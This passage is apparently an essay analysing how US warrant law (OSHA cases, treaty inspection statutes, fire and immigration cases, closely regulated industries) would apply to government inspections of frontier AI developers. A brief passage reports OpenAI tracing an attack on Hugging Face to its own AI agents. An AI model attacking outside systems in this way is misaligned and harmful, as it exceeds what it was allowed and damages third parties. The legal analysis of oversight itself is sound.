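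The good-faith exception deals with cases like these, where officials rely on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use evidence if the police had reasonably relied on a warrant from a neutral judge. The Court reasoned that excluding such evidence would punish the police for the judge's mistake and do little to deter misconduct. The exception does not cover officers who misled the judge or whose application was so weak that no reasonable officer would have trusted the warrant.

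Appeals courts have disagreed about how far these rules apply to safety inspections:

- In *Sarasota Concrete* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit let OSHRC exclude the evidence even though the inspector had a warrant.
- In *Federal Clearing Die Casting* (1982), the Seventh Circuit allowed the evidence because the inspectors had acted in good faith.
- In *Smith Steel* (1986), the Fifth Circuit held that OSHA could use improperly obtained evidence to make an employer correct a hazard. It could not use the evidence to fine the employer for past violations unless the good-faith exception applied.

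The Supreme Court has not decided whether the exclusionary rule applies in OSHA cases. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), it refused to apply the rule to civil deportation hearings. It added that presumably no one would argue that the rule should stop an agency from ordering repairs at a leaking hazardous waste dump.

Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a developer that proved a warrant invalid might avoid a fine but still have to obey an order to fix its access controls or stop using a model. That order could matter far more than the fine to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to contest the warrant before the inspection instead of waiting to challenge the evidence.

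### Two statutes for chemical and nuclear sites

Congress has twice written detailed warrant procedures for inspecting technically sensitive businesses. Both statutes, in the *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title of the U.S. Code, let international inspectors into private American sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 covers plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses. In a routine inspection, inspectors from the treaty's Technical Secretariat check whether a plant's activities match its declarations. In a challenge inspection, they investigate another country's suspicion that someone has broken the treaty. The US Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 covers visits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether the United States has reported its civilian nuclear activities correctly and completely.

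Under both statutes, the government normally has to ask for consent first, and the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can seek a warrant. The application is ex parte unless the government asks for a different procedure.

| | Routine chemical inspection | Challenge chemical inspection | Nuclear visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requests it | Technical Secretariat | Another treaty member | IAEA |
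| Warrant after a refusal | Administrative | Criminal | Administrative |
| Main showing | The treaty's procedures selected the site | Probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring | Specific evidence of a false or incomplete report, or a neutral plan |
| Maximum civil penalty for unlawful refusal | $25,000 a day | $25,000 a day | $25,000 a day |

For a routine chemical inspection, the government's affidavit has to cover these points:

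- The treaty is in force, and the site must report data and accept routine inspections.
- The inspection has one of the purposes in the statute, such as checking a plant's declarations.
- The affidavit lists the areas, items and documents that inspectors want to search or seize.
- The inspection stays within the yearly limits. For many types of plant, the limit is 20 routine inspections across the whole country.
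- The Technical Secretariat followed the treaty's selection procedures. For some plants it must choose at random, with weights for geography and for what it knows about each site.
- The inspection has an earliest start, a latest finish and a maximum length.

The warrant must cover the same points and name the inspectors if the government knows who they are. If the affidavit shows all this, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant.

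The nuclear statute requires a similar affidavit and includes both grounds for a warrant from *Barlow's*. The government must state either that it has probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete, or that it chose the location under a neutral plan. If it relies on specific evidence, it must also have reason to believe that the location contains evidence of the violation.

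The two statutes treat suspicion differently. Specific evidence of a false nuclear report can support an administrative warrant, but a challenge inspection of a chemical site requires a criminal warrant and ordinary probable cause. The stricter requirement gives the owner more protection, but it could put the United States in a difficult position, because another country's suspicion might justify an inspection under the treaty without being enough for an American judge to issue a warrant.

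Both statutes also leave unclear whether an owner can be penalized for insisting on a warrant. They let an owner withhold consent without giving a reason, but make it illegal to "willfully" refuse an inspection that the statute authorizes. The sensible reading is that an owner can be penalized only for refusing after the government gets a warrant. An AI statute should say this expressly.

### What an AI statute could copy

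An AI statute could reuse most of the warrant procedure, including the request for consent, the ex parte application, the list of points for the affidavit, the time limits and the naming of inspectors. It would also help to copy the nuclear statute's requirement that officials tell the judge whether they are relying on specific evidence or a neutral plan. But Congress should state clearly that magistrate judges can issue the warrants. The chemical weapons statute refers to a "United States magistrate judge" in one place and a "judge of the United States" in others, which could lead to disputes over who has the authority.

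Some of the chemical weapons statute's protections for businesses would also suit AI companies. Whoever runs the site decides who takes a sample, and nobody may send it to a laboratory outside the United States. An official who knowingly leaks protected information can go to prison for up to five years, according to the U.S. Code. The Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter lets owners sue the federal government for compensation if an international inspector's actions amount to taking their property. Similar rules for AI developers could cover leaked weights and test results.

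Neither statute lets OSHA or Environmental Protection Agency staff join inspections of private sites, so companies may worry less that one inspection will lead to several others. But the chemical weapons statute requires an FBI agent to accompany nearly every inspection team. An AI inspectorate should not copy that requirement for routine inspections, because a company could argue that the inspection was really a criminal investigation.

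The statutes also exclude research data unless the treaty requires access to it. That limit would not work at an AI developer, because safety tests and training records are research data. An AI law would have to list the research records that inspectors can see and exclude the rest.

Other clauses depend on the treaties. An international body chooses the sites, so an American official with a grudge against a company cannot easily pick it for inspection. A domestic AI inspectorate would choose its own sites, and a judge would have more reason to examine how it did so. The lottery in the hypothetical AI plan would provide some of the international body's independence. The President can block a chemical inspection that might threaten national security. That power makes sense when the inspectors are foreign, but in a domestic program it could let a President exempt a favored developer.

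The chemical weapons statute's notice rule would cause a more practical problem, because it could give an AI company time to delete files, which takes only seconds. The government must send the owner and operator written notice within six hours of learning about a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that. Notice is less of a risk at a chemical plant, which cannot easily remove a reactor or every trace of a substance in a short time.

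### Files that disappear before the inspection

On OSHA's timetable, the written account can take two days and the inspection may begin a day after the warrant arrives. A refusal can therefore give a company three days, even if the judge signs immediately. A developer could copy a two-terabyte set of weights to another site in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, then delete the original. It could make encrypted logs unreadable even faster by destroying the key.

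Getting a warrant before the visit would save days, but the inspectors might still wait in the lobby for half an hour while a lawyer read it. At a data center, the site manager could phone the developer, whose staff could delete files remotely. The inspectorate should therefore serve the developer's office and the data center at the same time, and the warrant should order both companies to stop deleting the records it names. The hypothetical plan involves so few visits a year that the inspectorate could get a warrant before each one.

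Even an unannounced inspection will find little if nobody kept records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

A duty to keep records would protect evidence before anyone knew an inspection was coming. Congress could require developers to keep access and training logs for five years, store a second copy with another company, and send the inspectorate a hash of each day's logs, which would expose any later change to them. If an engineer moved a model's weights without approval on October 3, the company would have to falsify the log before sending that day's hash to hide the transfer. The hash would not expose a log that was false from the start, or a transfer that the system never recorded.

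While applying for a warrant, the inspectorate could also order a company to preserve specific files. Federal law already lets officials who are seeking a court order require email and cloud storage providers to preserve a customer's records for 90 days. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this was not a seizure, since the customer could still use his account. An order that stopped a developer from deleting its own files would go further, so Congress should limit it to named records and a short period.

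The penalties in the treaty statutes would be too small to deter a large developer from destroying evidence. The maximum civil penalty for a record-keeping violation is $5,000 under the chemical weapons statute and $25,000 under the nuclear one. Even a daily fine of $25,000 would total only about $9.1 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold for the largest developers. Under general criminal law, someone who destroys records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult if the company normally deletes old logs.

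A retention rule would make deleting logs a violation. Congress could also let the inspectorate presume, in civil cases, that a missing log would have shown a violation unless the company could explain the loss. A company that lost a log to a disk failure could respond by producing a second copy.

Of these methods, I would rely most on record-keeping, because advance warrants still leave the company a few minutes to delete data, and penalties work only if someone discovers the deletion.

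An inspectorate could combine a preservation order with a warrant in two stages. On the first day, inspectors would check the locks, record hashes of the named logs and put a sealed copy in the court's custody. They would not open the copy for three working days, so the company could ask a judge to quash the warrant before officials read anything. This would delay the inspection without giving the company time to change the evidence, though it would not suit a case where a model was already causing harm. The order should cover the records, not the machines, because shutting down a training cluster for three days could cost the developer far more than the inspection would.

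## When an inspection becomes a criminal search

Inspectors who open a developer's sealed access logs to look for missing approvals may also find evidence of a crime. Suppose the logs show that an engineer copied a model's weights to a server abroad the night before he resigned. That could be theft, but the inspectors got the logs with an administrative warrant, which required much less evidence than the police would have needed for a criminal one.

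*Camara* allowed the lower standard partly because housing inspections were not meant to find evidence of crime. If officials could use the same warrants to build a prosecution, the police could send an inspector to any company they suspected without good evidence. Courts therefore ask what the officials are looking for. The leading cases concern burned buildings, where the same investigator may look for both faulty wiring and signs of arson.

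### The furniture store and the crock pot

Shortly before midnight on January 21, 1970, a fire broke out at a furniture store in Oakland County, Michigan. Firefighters found two plastic containers of flammable liquid, and the fire chief called a police detective. Smoke and steam made it hard to see, and the chief and the detective left at 4 a.m. Later that morning, the detective and an assistant fire chief returned and removed pieces of carpet and stairs with burn marks that suggested a fuse. Over the next few weeks, a state police arson specialist visited several times, had the furnace and television sets examined, and found a piece of fuse. No one had a warrant for any of these visits. A Michigan court convicted the two men who ran the store of conspiring to burn it.

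In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court majority treated the first morning's visits as a continuation of the emergency, but excluded the evidence from the specialist's later visits. Justice Stewart wrote that once the emergency is over, officials need an administrative warrant to go back and look for the cause. If they find evidence of arson during that search, prosecutors can use it at trial. But if officials already have probable cause to suspect arson and want more evidence for a prosecution, they need a criminal warrant. Justice White would have drawn the line earlier, because the state courts had found that a criminal investigation was under way by the first morning.

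The Court returned to the problem after a fire in Detroit on October 18, 1980, at the home of Raymond and Emma Jean Clifford, who were away camping. Firefighters left at 7:04 a.m. An hour later, the fire department told an arson investigator, Lieutenant Beyer, that it suspected arson. Beyer, who also had no warrant, did not arrive until about 1 p.m. because he had other work. In the basement, he and his partner found fuel cans and a crock pot wired to a timer, and determined that the fire had started there. They then went upstairs and searched drawers and closets, which were full of old clothes. They also noticed nails on the walls but no pictures, and video cassettes but no player. These details suggested that someone had moved the valuables out before the fire.

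In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a search of a house after a fire was unreasonable, though Justice Lewis Powell wrote for only four of them. Powell thought the "primary object" of a search determines which warrant officials need. An administrative warrant is enough if they mainly want to find the cause of a fire, but they need a criminal warrant and ordinary probable cause if they mainly want evidence of a crime. An administrative warrant could have covered the search of the basement, but not the later search upstairs, because the investigators already knew what had caused the fire.

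The rule about the upstairs rooms has broader support than Powell's test. Stevens, the fifth vote, would have required advance notice to the owners instead of an administrative warrant. But he noted that all nine justices agreed that officials who know where and how a fire started need ordinary probable cause to search the rest of the building.

Suspicion of a crime does not by itself turn an inspection into a criminal search. Powell would have let Beyer into the basement on an administrative warrant even though Beyer knew that his department suspected arson. At oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, Michigan's lawyer admitted that arson investigators have several purposes and that the search was "not purely an administrative search". Powell accepted that there would often be no bright line between the two, so a judge has to infer the purpose from what the officials knew, what they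 asked for and where they looked. An investigator digging through debris under the basement stairs may be looking for the fire's cause or for a culprit, but one who notes the nails on a bedroom wall already knows the cause and is looking for evidence of a crime.

Inspectors investigating how a model's weights left a facility can read the access log, find the control that failed and check whether it still fails. Once they know that an engineer used his own valid login, searching his messages to learn who paid him would be a search for evidence of a crime, as it was in Michigan v. Clifford when investigators searched the Cliffords' closets after finding the cause of a house fire.

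### An incident of unknown cause

The fire cases may also give an AI inspectorate a kind of warrant that the OSHA cases do not. At Mar-Jac's poultry plant, OSHA needed evidence of a violation, and injuries alone were not enough, but a fire investigator does not have to suspect that anyone broke a rule. According to Powell, officials only need to show that a fire of unknown origin has occurred, that the search is reasonable in scope and will not intrude unnecessarily, and that they will carry it out at a reasonable time. Five justices had already accepted the basic idea in *Tyler*, where Stewart added that the judge might consider how often officials had already entered, how long ago the fire was, and whether the owner still used the building.

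Congress could create a similar warrant for AI incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. On July 21, 2026, the day after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, an official could have applied for one to inspect the test systems without first finding that OpenAI had broken a commitment in its safety framework.

OpenAI could have answered that it was already investigating the cause itself. A court might also refuse to extend the rule beyond fires. Fire departments have investigated the causes of fires for generations, but officials have no such history with AI incidents. A working AI company also has far more private information to lose than a burned-out furniture store.

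### Two views of immigration raids

Immigration officers have used administrative warrants to look for people rather than dangerous conditions. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) got a warrant to search Blackie's House of Beef, a restaurant in Washington, D.C., because it had information that people working there were in the country illegally. A trial court ruled for the restaurant because the warrant did not describe the people the officers wanted and the evidence fell short of ordinary probable cause.

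The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Blackie's House of Beef, Inc. v. Castillo* (1981). As the legal blog Inside Privacy explains, the court thought an immigration raid differed from both an OSHA inspection and a criminal investigation. The warrant therefore needed only enough "specificity and reliability" to control the officers' discretion. The court relied heavily on the fact that the law did not then punish employers for knowingly hiring unauthorized workers. The Ninth Circuit followed that decision in September 1986. Two months later, President Reagan signed a law that created civil and criminal penalties for such employers.

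On May 7, 2025, the government asked a federal court in Texas for a "Blackie's warrant". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which replaced the INS in this role, wanted to enter a business, search any locked rooms for people in the country illegally, and investigate whether the employer made a practice of hiring them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), he gave three reasons:

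- The search was "inherently criminal" because the owners could face criminal penalties for employing the workers.
- Officers who want to search for and seize a person need a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which requires ordinary probable cause.
- The proposed warrant was too open. The government had identified particular employees who seemed to be using other people's Social Security numbers, but it asked to search the whole business for anyone who might be in the country illegally.

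Edison's objection to seizing people does not depend on penalties for the employer. He quoted an Illinois federal judge who rejected this use of administrative warrants in 1982 because a warrant to search premises does not authorize officers to seize the people they find there. He also cited a 1979 official note on Rule 41 warrants for deportable aliens, and pointed out that neither the D.C. Circuit nor the Ninth Circuit had mentioned it.

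On the warrant's scope, Edison relied on a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision against geofence warrants, which seek data on every phone in an area. That comparison may be weaker now that the Supreme Court has left the question of particularity open in *Chatrie*. But his basic point does not depend on the comparison, because a warrant to search everywhere for anyone leaves nearly every choice to the officers.

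Edison noted in his first decision that the district court could not review it, although the government could apply again. The government then filed a nearly identical application with another judge, who sent it back to Edison. Edison refused again on June 9 and criticized the government for forum-shopping, according to Buchanan's *Understanding ICE Warrants*.

No later decision that follows or rejects Edison's reasoning seems to have attracted much notice, but the Texas application was under seal, and other judges could have granted or refused similar ones without publishing an opinion. In September 2026, a federal judge in Alabama temporarily blocked three possible immigration enforcement policies, including one that seemed to let officers enter private construction sites without a warrant. He relied partly on *Barlow's*, according to Mondaq's *Construction Workers Triumph Over ICE Policies*.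 The Alabama case concerned entries with no warrant at all, but if other courts agree with the judge, ICE will have more reason to apply for Blackie's warrants, and more judges will have to decide whether Edison was right.

### Whether a possible prosecution is enough

Edison's first reason, taken literally, would rule out administrative warrants for many ordinary safety inspections. He wrote that the warrant in *Barlow's* did not involve anyone's potential criminal liability. OSHA had no evidence of a crime at Barlow's company, but under section 17(e) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an employer whose willful violation of a safety standard kills a worker can go to prison for up to six months. In *Camara*, White mentioned the criminal enforcement of housing codes as a reason to require a warrant, but still allowed an administrative one.

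Something else must therefore separate the Texas raid from a housing inspection. The number of violations that count as crimes can't explain the difference, because the criminal provision ICE cited covers only a pattern or practice of illegal hiring. Officials' existing evidence about the site can't explain it either, because *Barlow's* allows administrative warrants based on specific evidence.

ICE's stated purpose is a better explanation. ICE told the judge that it wanted to investigate the employer's hiring practices, and its legal memorandum cited the criminal provision. Under Powell's test, that came close to admitting that it wanted evidence of a crime. The government could reply that its primary object was to find and deport workers, which is a civil matter.

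The two kinds of visit also end differently. A housing inspector who finds dangerous wiring can order the owner to repair it. Once inside, ICE officers could have used their existing powers to arrest anyone they believed to be in the country illegally. This difference makes Edison's second reason stronger than his first, but it would not apply to an AI inspectorate with no power to arrest anyone.

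Rehnquist, dissenting in *Clifford*, described housing inspections as having an "essentially noncriminal focus". His phrase fits the cases better than Edison's rule does. An inspection can have that focus even if the law punishes some violations as crimes, provided the inspectors are there to find and correct violations. The Supreme Court took a similar view of warrantless inspections in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

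A developer could still cite Edison's decision, though it does not bind other judges. In San Francisco, the developer might do better with the Ninth Circuit's 1986 decision, which allowed the immigration warrant under a lower standard partly because employers faced no penalties. The developer could argue that a law with criminal penalties therefore requires a criminal warrant. The inspectorate would have to respond with *Camara* and *Barlow's*, which are Supreme Court decisions.

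### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make this a practical question. Under section 8 of the text that the House received in July, anyone who willfully violated an emergency order, or willfully got someone else to do so, could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The civil penalty would be up to $10 million for each day of a violation and would not require willfulness.

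If Congress added a power of entry, inspectors would want to check that a developer under an emergency order had stopped using the model. Their visit would be closer to a criminal search than a typical OSHA inspection, because a willful violation would be a crime even if nobody died. The developer would already have received a document naming the model and the restrictions. If inspectors found the model running a week after the deadline, they might have most of the evidence for a prosecution.

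Some violations could still be honest mistakes. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model, such as compressed copies, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A research team might keep using a compressed copy without realizing that the order applied to it. Inspectors could discover this by checking which weights the company's servers had loaded, without knowing who had approved the use or whether that person had read the order. A prosecutor would need those facts to prove willfulness, and an inspector would probably need a criminal warrant to search executives' messages for them.

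A fixed schedule would help show that the visits had a civil purpose. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days unless renewed, so a developer could be under orders for 135 days. The inspectorate's plan could require a visit on the seventh day and every 30 days after that, or five visits in that time. Every developer under an order would get the same schedule, whether or not anyone suspected it of disobeying.

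Suppose an employee reported that the chief executive was secretly running the model at night. The inspectorate could apply for a specific-evidence warrant and argue that it mainly wanted to get the model switched off, much as fire officials may check that a fire will not start again. But if the tip established ordinary probable cause, prosecutors could seek a criminal warrant instead. A criminal warrant would be safer because the company could not argue that officials had used the wrong kind.

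### When inspectors find evidence of a crime

Under both fire decisions, officials conducting a valid inspection can seize evidence of crime in plain view, and prosecutors can use it to get a criminal warrant. But the officials cannot use it to widen their own search without going back to a judge.

It can be hard to say what is in plain view on a computer. The officer in *Arizona v. Hicks* had to move stereo equipment to read some of the serial numbers, and the Supreme Court held that moving it was a search. Opening a folder that the warrant did not cover would probably be a search too. If the warrant covers the access log, the entry showing that the engineer copied the weights is in plain view, but his email is not, even if the same administrator's password opens it.

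The inspectors should therefore save the log entry, record its hash and the time they found it, and call the inspectorate's lawyers. They should leave the engineer's desk and files alone. If he might delete something, the lawyers can seek a preservation order while prosecutors apply for a criminal warrant.

Whether the inspectors can continue their own work probably depends on why they came. If they came only to find out how the weights had left, they should stop once the log shows this, as Beyer should have stopped in the basement. If they came under a neutral plan to check locks, logs and training records, the discovery has not changed their purpose, so they can probably finish that list, but they should not add the engineer's office to it.

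### Keeping prosecutors out of inspections

Letting prosecutors influence where inspectors go is more dangerous than giving them what an inspection finds. In *Tyler*, Stevens pointed out that under the majority's approach, the less reason an official has to suspect a crime, the less he has to show a judge. The police might therefore prefer not to collect evidence first. A prosecutor with a hunch about an AI developer could ask the inspectorate to visit, then wait for the results.

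Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would bring civil cases to enforce emergency orders, and prosecutors in his department would presumably handle the criminal ones. The largest developers and their private verifiers would have to show him unredacted assessment reports on request, and verifiers could refer violations to him. The clauses on these reports and referrals do not separate the department's civil lawyers from its prosecutors. That may be acceptable while the reports come from private verifiers, but if government inspectors also supplied reports, a developer could argue that the inspectorate was collecting evidence for the prosecutors.

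A law that let officials enter AI facilities could reduce this risk with four rules:

- Prosecutors could not request, schedule or join an inspection, and the inspectorate would keep a record of any contact with them about a company.
- The affidavit would tell the judge about any criminal investigation of the company that the inspectorate knew of.
- A lawyer outside the inspection team would decide whether to refer evidence to prosecutors, and would normally wait until the visit was over.
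- After a referral, inspectors could not return to look into the same suspected crime. They could still make scheduled visits and check that any danger had ended.

Congress could go further and ban inspectors from sharing any evidence with the police, but they would then have to withhold even proof that someone had stolen a model's weights. The Fourth Amendment does not require such a ban, which could make a theft much harder to stop.

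The disclosure rule would probably do the most good because a judge who knows that prosecutors are already investigating the company can ask why the inspectorate wants to go in now. The inspectorate could easily answer if a lottery had selected the site before the investigation began, but it would have more trouble answering if an official had added the site to the list after a call from a prosecutor.

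## Inspection without a warrant

The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries. Federal mine inspectors and the officials who check gun dealers' stock, for example, do not have to explain to a judge why they want to inspect a company. Congress might try to add frontier AI to these industries. Officials can also enter without a warrant in an emergency or with the company's consent. Alternatively, Congress could require developers to admit private auditors instead of government inspectors.

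### From liquor to hotels

The Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a decision about dog kennels, traces the exception to *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970). A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party in New York noticed a possible liquor tax violation. Agents later returned, and when the caterer refused to unlock a storeroom, they broke in and took bottles. The Supreme Court held that Congress could authorize liquor inspections without warrants. England and the colonies had allowed them, and so had Congress in 1791, the year the states ratified the Fourth Amendment. But the agents still lost, because the statute let the government fine a dealer who refused entry but did not let agents break the lock.

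Gun regulation was newer, so in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) the Court relied more on the need for surprise. An agent had found two sawed-off rifles in the locked storeroom of a pawnshop owner licensed to sell sporting weapons. The Court thought that inspections of gun dealers had to be unannounced and perhaps frequent, because dealers could hide violations more easily than building owners could hide the defects at issue in *See*. A dealer who accepts a federal license also knows that inspectors will come, and every year he receives a copy of the laws that define their authority.

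The Court refused in *Barlow's* to extend the exception to all employers, but it later applied the exception to mines. In July 1978, a federal inspector visited the Waukesha Lime and Stone Company's quarries to see whether it had corrected 25 violations. About an hour into the inspection, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, demanded a warrant. The law required inspectors to visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, to return to check on past violations, and to arrive without notice.

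In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court held that federal mine safety inspections did not need warrants. Owners knew from the inspection schedule that inspectors would come, and from detailed safety standards what they would look for. Inspectors also could not force their way in. If an owner refused, the Secretary of Labor had to ask a court for an injunction, and the owner could raise any special privacy concerns there. The judge hearing the case does not have to find administrative probable cause.

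The current test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers asked a junkyard owner for his license and his record of cars and parts, and he had neither. They copied down identification numbers and found stolen vehicles. New York's law on automobile junkyards was less than ten years old, but the Court treated these businesses as a new branch of an old trade. The city had inspected junk shops without warrants for at least 140 years, and 38 other states had similar laws on automobile junkyards. Even in a closely regulated industry, however, a warrantless inspection has to meet three conditions:

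- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to further the regulatory scheme.
- The program is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. The law must tell owners about the inspections, define what they cover, and limit the inspectors' discretion.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. The Court struck down the requirement 5–4. It pointed out that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so did many other businesses, and running a hotel was not inherently dangerous.

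Because the exception did not apply, the city had to offer precompliance review, a chance for the hotel to have a neutral decision-maker consider the demand before it faced a penalty for refusing. This need not help a dishonest hotel owner, since the Court said that officers could guard a register until a judge ruled on a motion to quash, or get an ex parte warrant if they needed surprise.

| Business | History of regulation | Danger | Closely regulated? |
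|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor (*Colonnade*) | Warrantless inspections since before 1791 | Not the main reason | Yes |
| Firearms (*Biswell*) | Shorter | Violent crime | Yes |
| Stone quarries (*Dewey*) | Federal rules since 1966 | Accidents and illness | Yes |
| Automobile junkyards (*Burger*) | Under ten years, but junk shops for 140 | Car theft | Yes |
| Hotels (*Patel*) | General business rules | None inherent | No |
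| Boarding and training kennels (*Johnson*) | About 34 years | None inherent | No |

### The Kansas kennel

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law let inspectors visit without notice or a warrant, and charged $200 if nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes of their arrival. It also treated accepting a kennel license as consent to these visits. The couple sued in 2022.

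Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the case the next year because she thought kennels were "pervasively regulated". According to Courthouse News, she noted that Johnson had known about the inspections for more than 22 years. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit revived the couple's Fourth Amendment claims and told her to consider the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar ones, and whether the industry would threaten the public if left unregulated.

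After a trial, Vratil ruled for the couple in June 2025. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), published on animallaw.info, she found that kennels were not closely regulated. Kansas had detailed rules on matters from feeding to pest control, which counted in the state's favor. But 34 years of inspections was a short history, only nine states had similar surprise visits, and boarding or training dogs is not inherently dangerous.

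She also found that Kansas would have failed two of *Burger*'s conditions even if kennels had been closely regulated. The state had not shown a real need to regulate these kennels through warrantless searches, because dog owners already had a strong reason to watch how kennels treated their pets and a veterinarian had to inspect each kennel every year. It also had not shown that it needed to do without warrants. It had been able to seek them since 2012 and never had, although getting one could take 15 minutes or less. Kansas did meet the condition that there be an adequate substitute for a warrant, because its inspection schedule required inspectors to return every 15 to 24 months to kennels with good records and more often to those with bad ones.

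Kansas officials can still inspect kennels before granting a license, after a complaint, with consent or with an administrative warrant, as Hawkins explains in *A new federal ruling may reshape how Kansas conducts inspections*. The state's agriculture department said it was obeying the injunction, according to Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

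Vratil's ruling does not bind other judges, but the Tenth Circuit's opinion binds the federal trial courts in its six states. The opinion makes the exception much harder to use, because the government needs evidence from experience that warrants would not work. The possibility that a business could hide a violation is not enough. Two other appeals courts have required similar proof. The Sixth Circuit rejected warrantless inspections of precious-metal dealers' records after an official testified that only one dealer had refused in three years. The Third Circuit rejected them for the records of producers of sexually explicit material. The FBI had given notice before about a third of those inspections and had reported no falsified records.

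The Tenth Circuit also concluded that a legislature cannot make an industry closely regulated just by ordering warrantless inspections of it, since every law that did so would then justify itself.

### Whether frontier AI could qualify

Today a frontier developer would easily win on the first and third of the Tenth Circuit's factors. Inspectors have no history of entering AI companies without warrants, and no state frontier law is known to allow it, whereas nine states allowed it for dog kennels. The developer would also have the better argument on the second factor, because duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents do not warn a company that inspectors may arrive unannounced.

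A cloud provider that rents servers to hospitals and banks could also argue that it belongs to the data storage business, even if one of its customers trains frontier models. In the GPS tracker case, the Fifth Circuit would not treat charter boats as part of the fishing industry as a whole, because federal law distinguished charter boats from the rest of the industry and they made up a tiny part of it. Congress would therefore need to write rules for the data centers themselves, such as licenses for those that train covered models.

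The government's best authority is a passage in *Dewey*. The quarry company argued that the exception did not apply because federal rules had covered quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that the length of regulation could not be the only test, because that would produce "absurd results". Under such a test, a new industry that posed "enormous potential safety and health problems", such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant.

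If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the government could invoke this passage by arguing that Congress had put frontier AI in the same class of danger as nuclear power. The Act is concerned with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

The case was about quarries, though, and mining was an old and plainly hazardous industry, so the Court did not need the remark about nuclear power to decide it. Nuclear power is also an awkward comparison for AI, because AI developers have built their businesses without licenses. Private companies have needed a federal license to run a reactor since the 1950s, when Congress first let them own one, so they never had much reason to expect privacy from inspectors.

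*Patel* did not overrule *Dewey*, and in one respect it helped the government. The Court noted that every closely regulated industry had posed a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which made danger more important than it had been. The Tenth Circuit concluded that danger can also count in the government's favor, and that a new industry posing a substantial new threat could still qualify as closely regulated without a history of regulation. It again gave nuclear power as the example. This did not affect the result, because nobody claimed that kennels were comparable to nuclear reactors, but it is the clearest sign so far that the *Dewey* passage is still good law.

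Appeals courts disagree about whether a business must be dangerous to fall under the exception. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. This matters more to harmless businesses than to frontier developers, because even the Eighth Circuit has not said that danger is enough without regulation. A developer would also point out that *Patel*'s list is short. That argument may be weaker in San Francisco, since the Ninth Circuit applied the exception to massage businesses in 2021, six years after *Patel*.

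I think the nuclear passage in *Dewey* lets a court allow warrantless inspections of an industry without a long history of regulation, but only if the industry is thoroughly regulated now. Under *Dewey*, the result depends on how pervasive and regular the federal rules are. Congress would therefore have to regulate frontier developers thoroughly before it could expect a court to allow warrantless inspections of them. The FRONTIER Act would be a large step in that direction, because its duties apply to a handful of companies and go far beyond the general rules that covered hotels.

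Congress may also have a limited time to use the passage. When Kansas argued that kennels were a new industry, Vratil asked whether they had been new in 1991, when the state began regulating them. Congress could plausibly call frontier AI a new industry if it created an inspection program in 2028, but if it waited until 2045, developers could say that they had operated for decades without inspectors.

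### A statute tested against Burger

Even if a court accepted that frontier AI was closely regulated, the statute would still have to meet *Burger*'s three conditions. A statute modeled on the mine law could license frontier developers and the data centers they use. Inspectors would have to visit each training data center four times a year and all other AI facilities twice, without notice and during working hours. They could check locks, access logs and training records, but could not access model weights. If a company refused an inspection, the inspectorate would have to ask a court for an injunction.

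The government would probably meet the substantial interest condition. Under the Tenth Circuit's approach, it would need to show that AI developers contribute to the danger and that regulating them would reduce it. It could point to the attack on Hugging Face and to any thefts of weights. A developer might answer that it already has every reason to protect its weights, just as a kennel has every reason to keep its customers' dogs healthy. But unlike a dog owner, who can see that a dog has been neglected, a customer of an AI company cannot see who has access to the weights. Many of the people a stolen model could harm would also not be customers.

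Necessity would be the hardest condition to meet, because the inspectorate would need relatively few warrants. The statute would require 132 visits a year to the 61 facilities in the hypothetical plan, 20 to training sites and 112 to the others. In the two years after *Barlow's*, magistrates granted OSHA about 580 warrants a year. Even if AI companies refused every visit, the inspectorate would need fewer than a quarter as many.

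The government gains little from arguing that developers can delete files quickly, since inspectors can arrive unannounced with an ex parte warrant. The FRONTIER Act's private audits could also count against the government. In Kansas, Vratil called the state's kennel inspections "cumulative" because veterinarians already visited the kennels.

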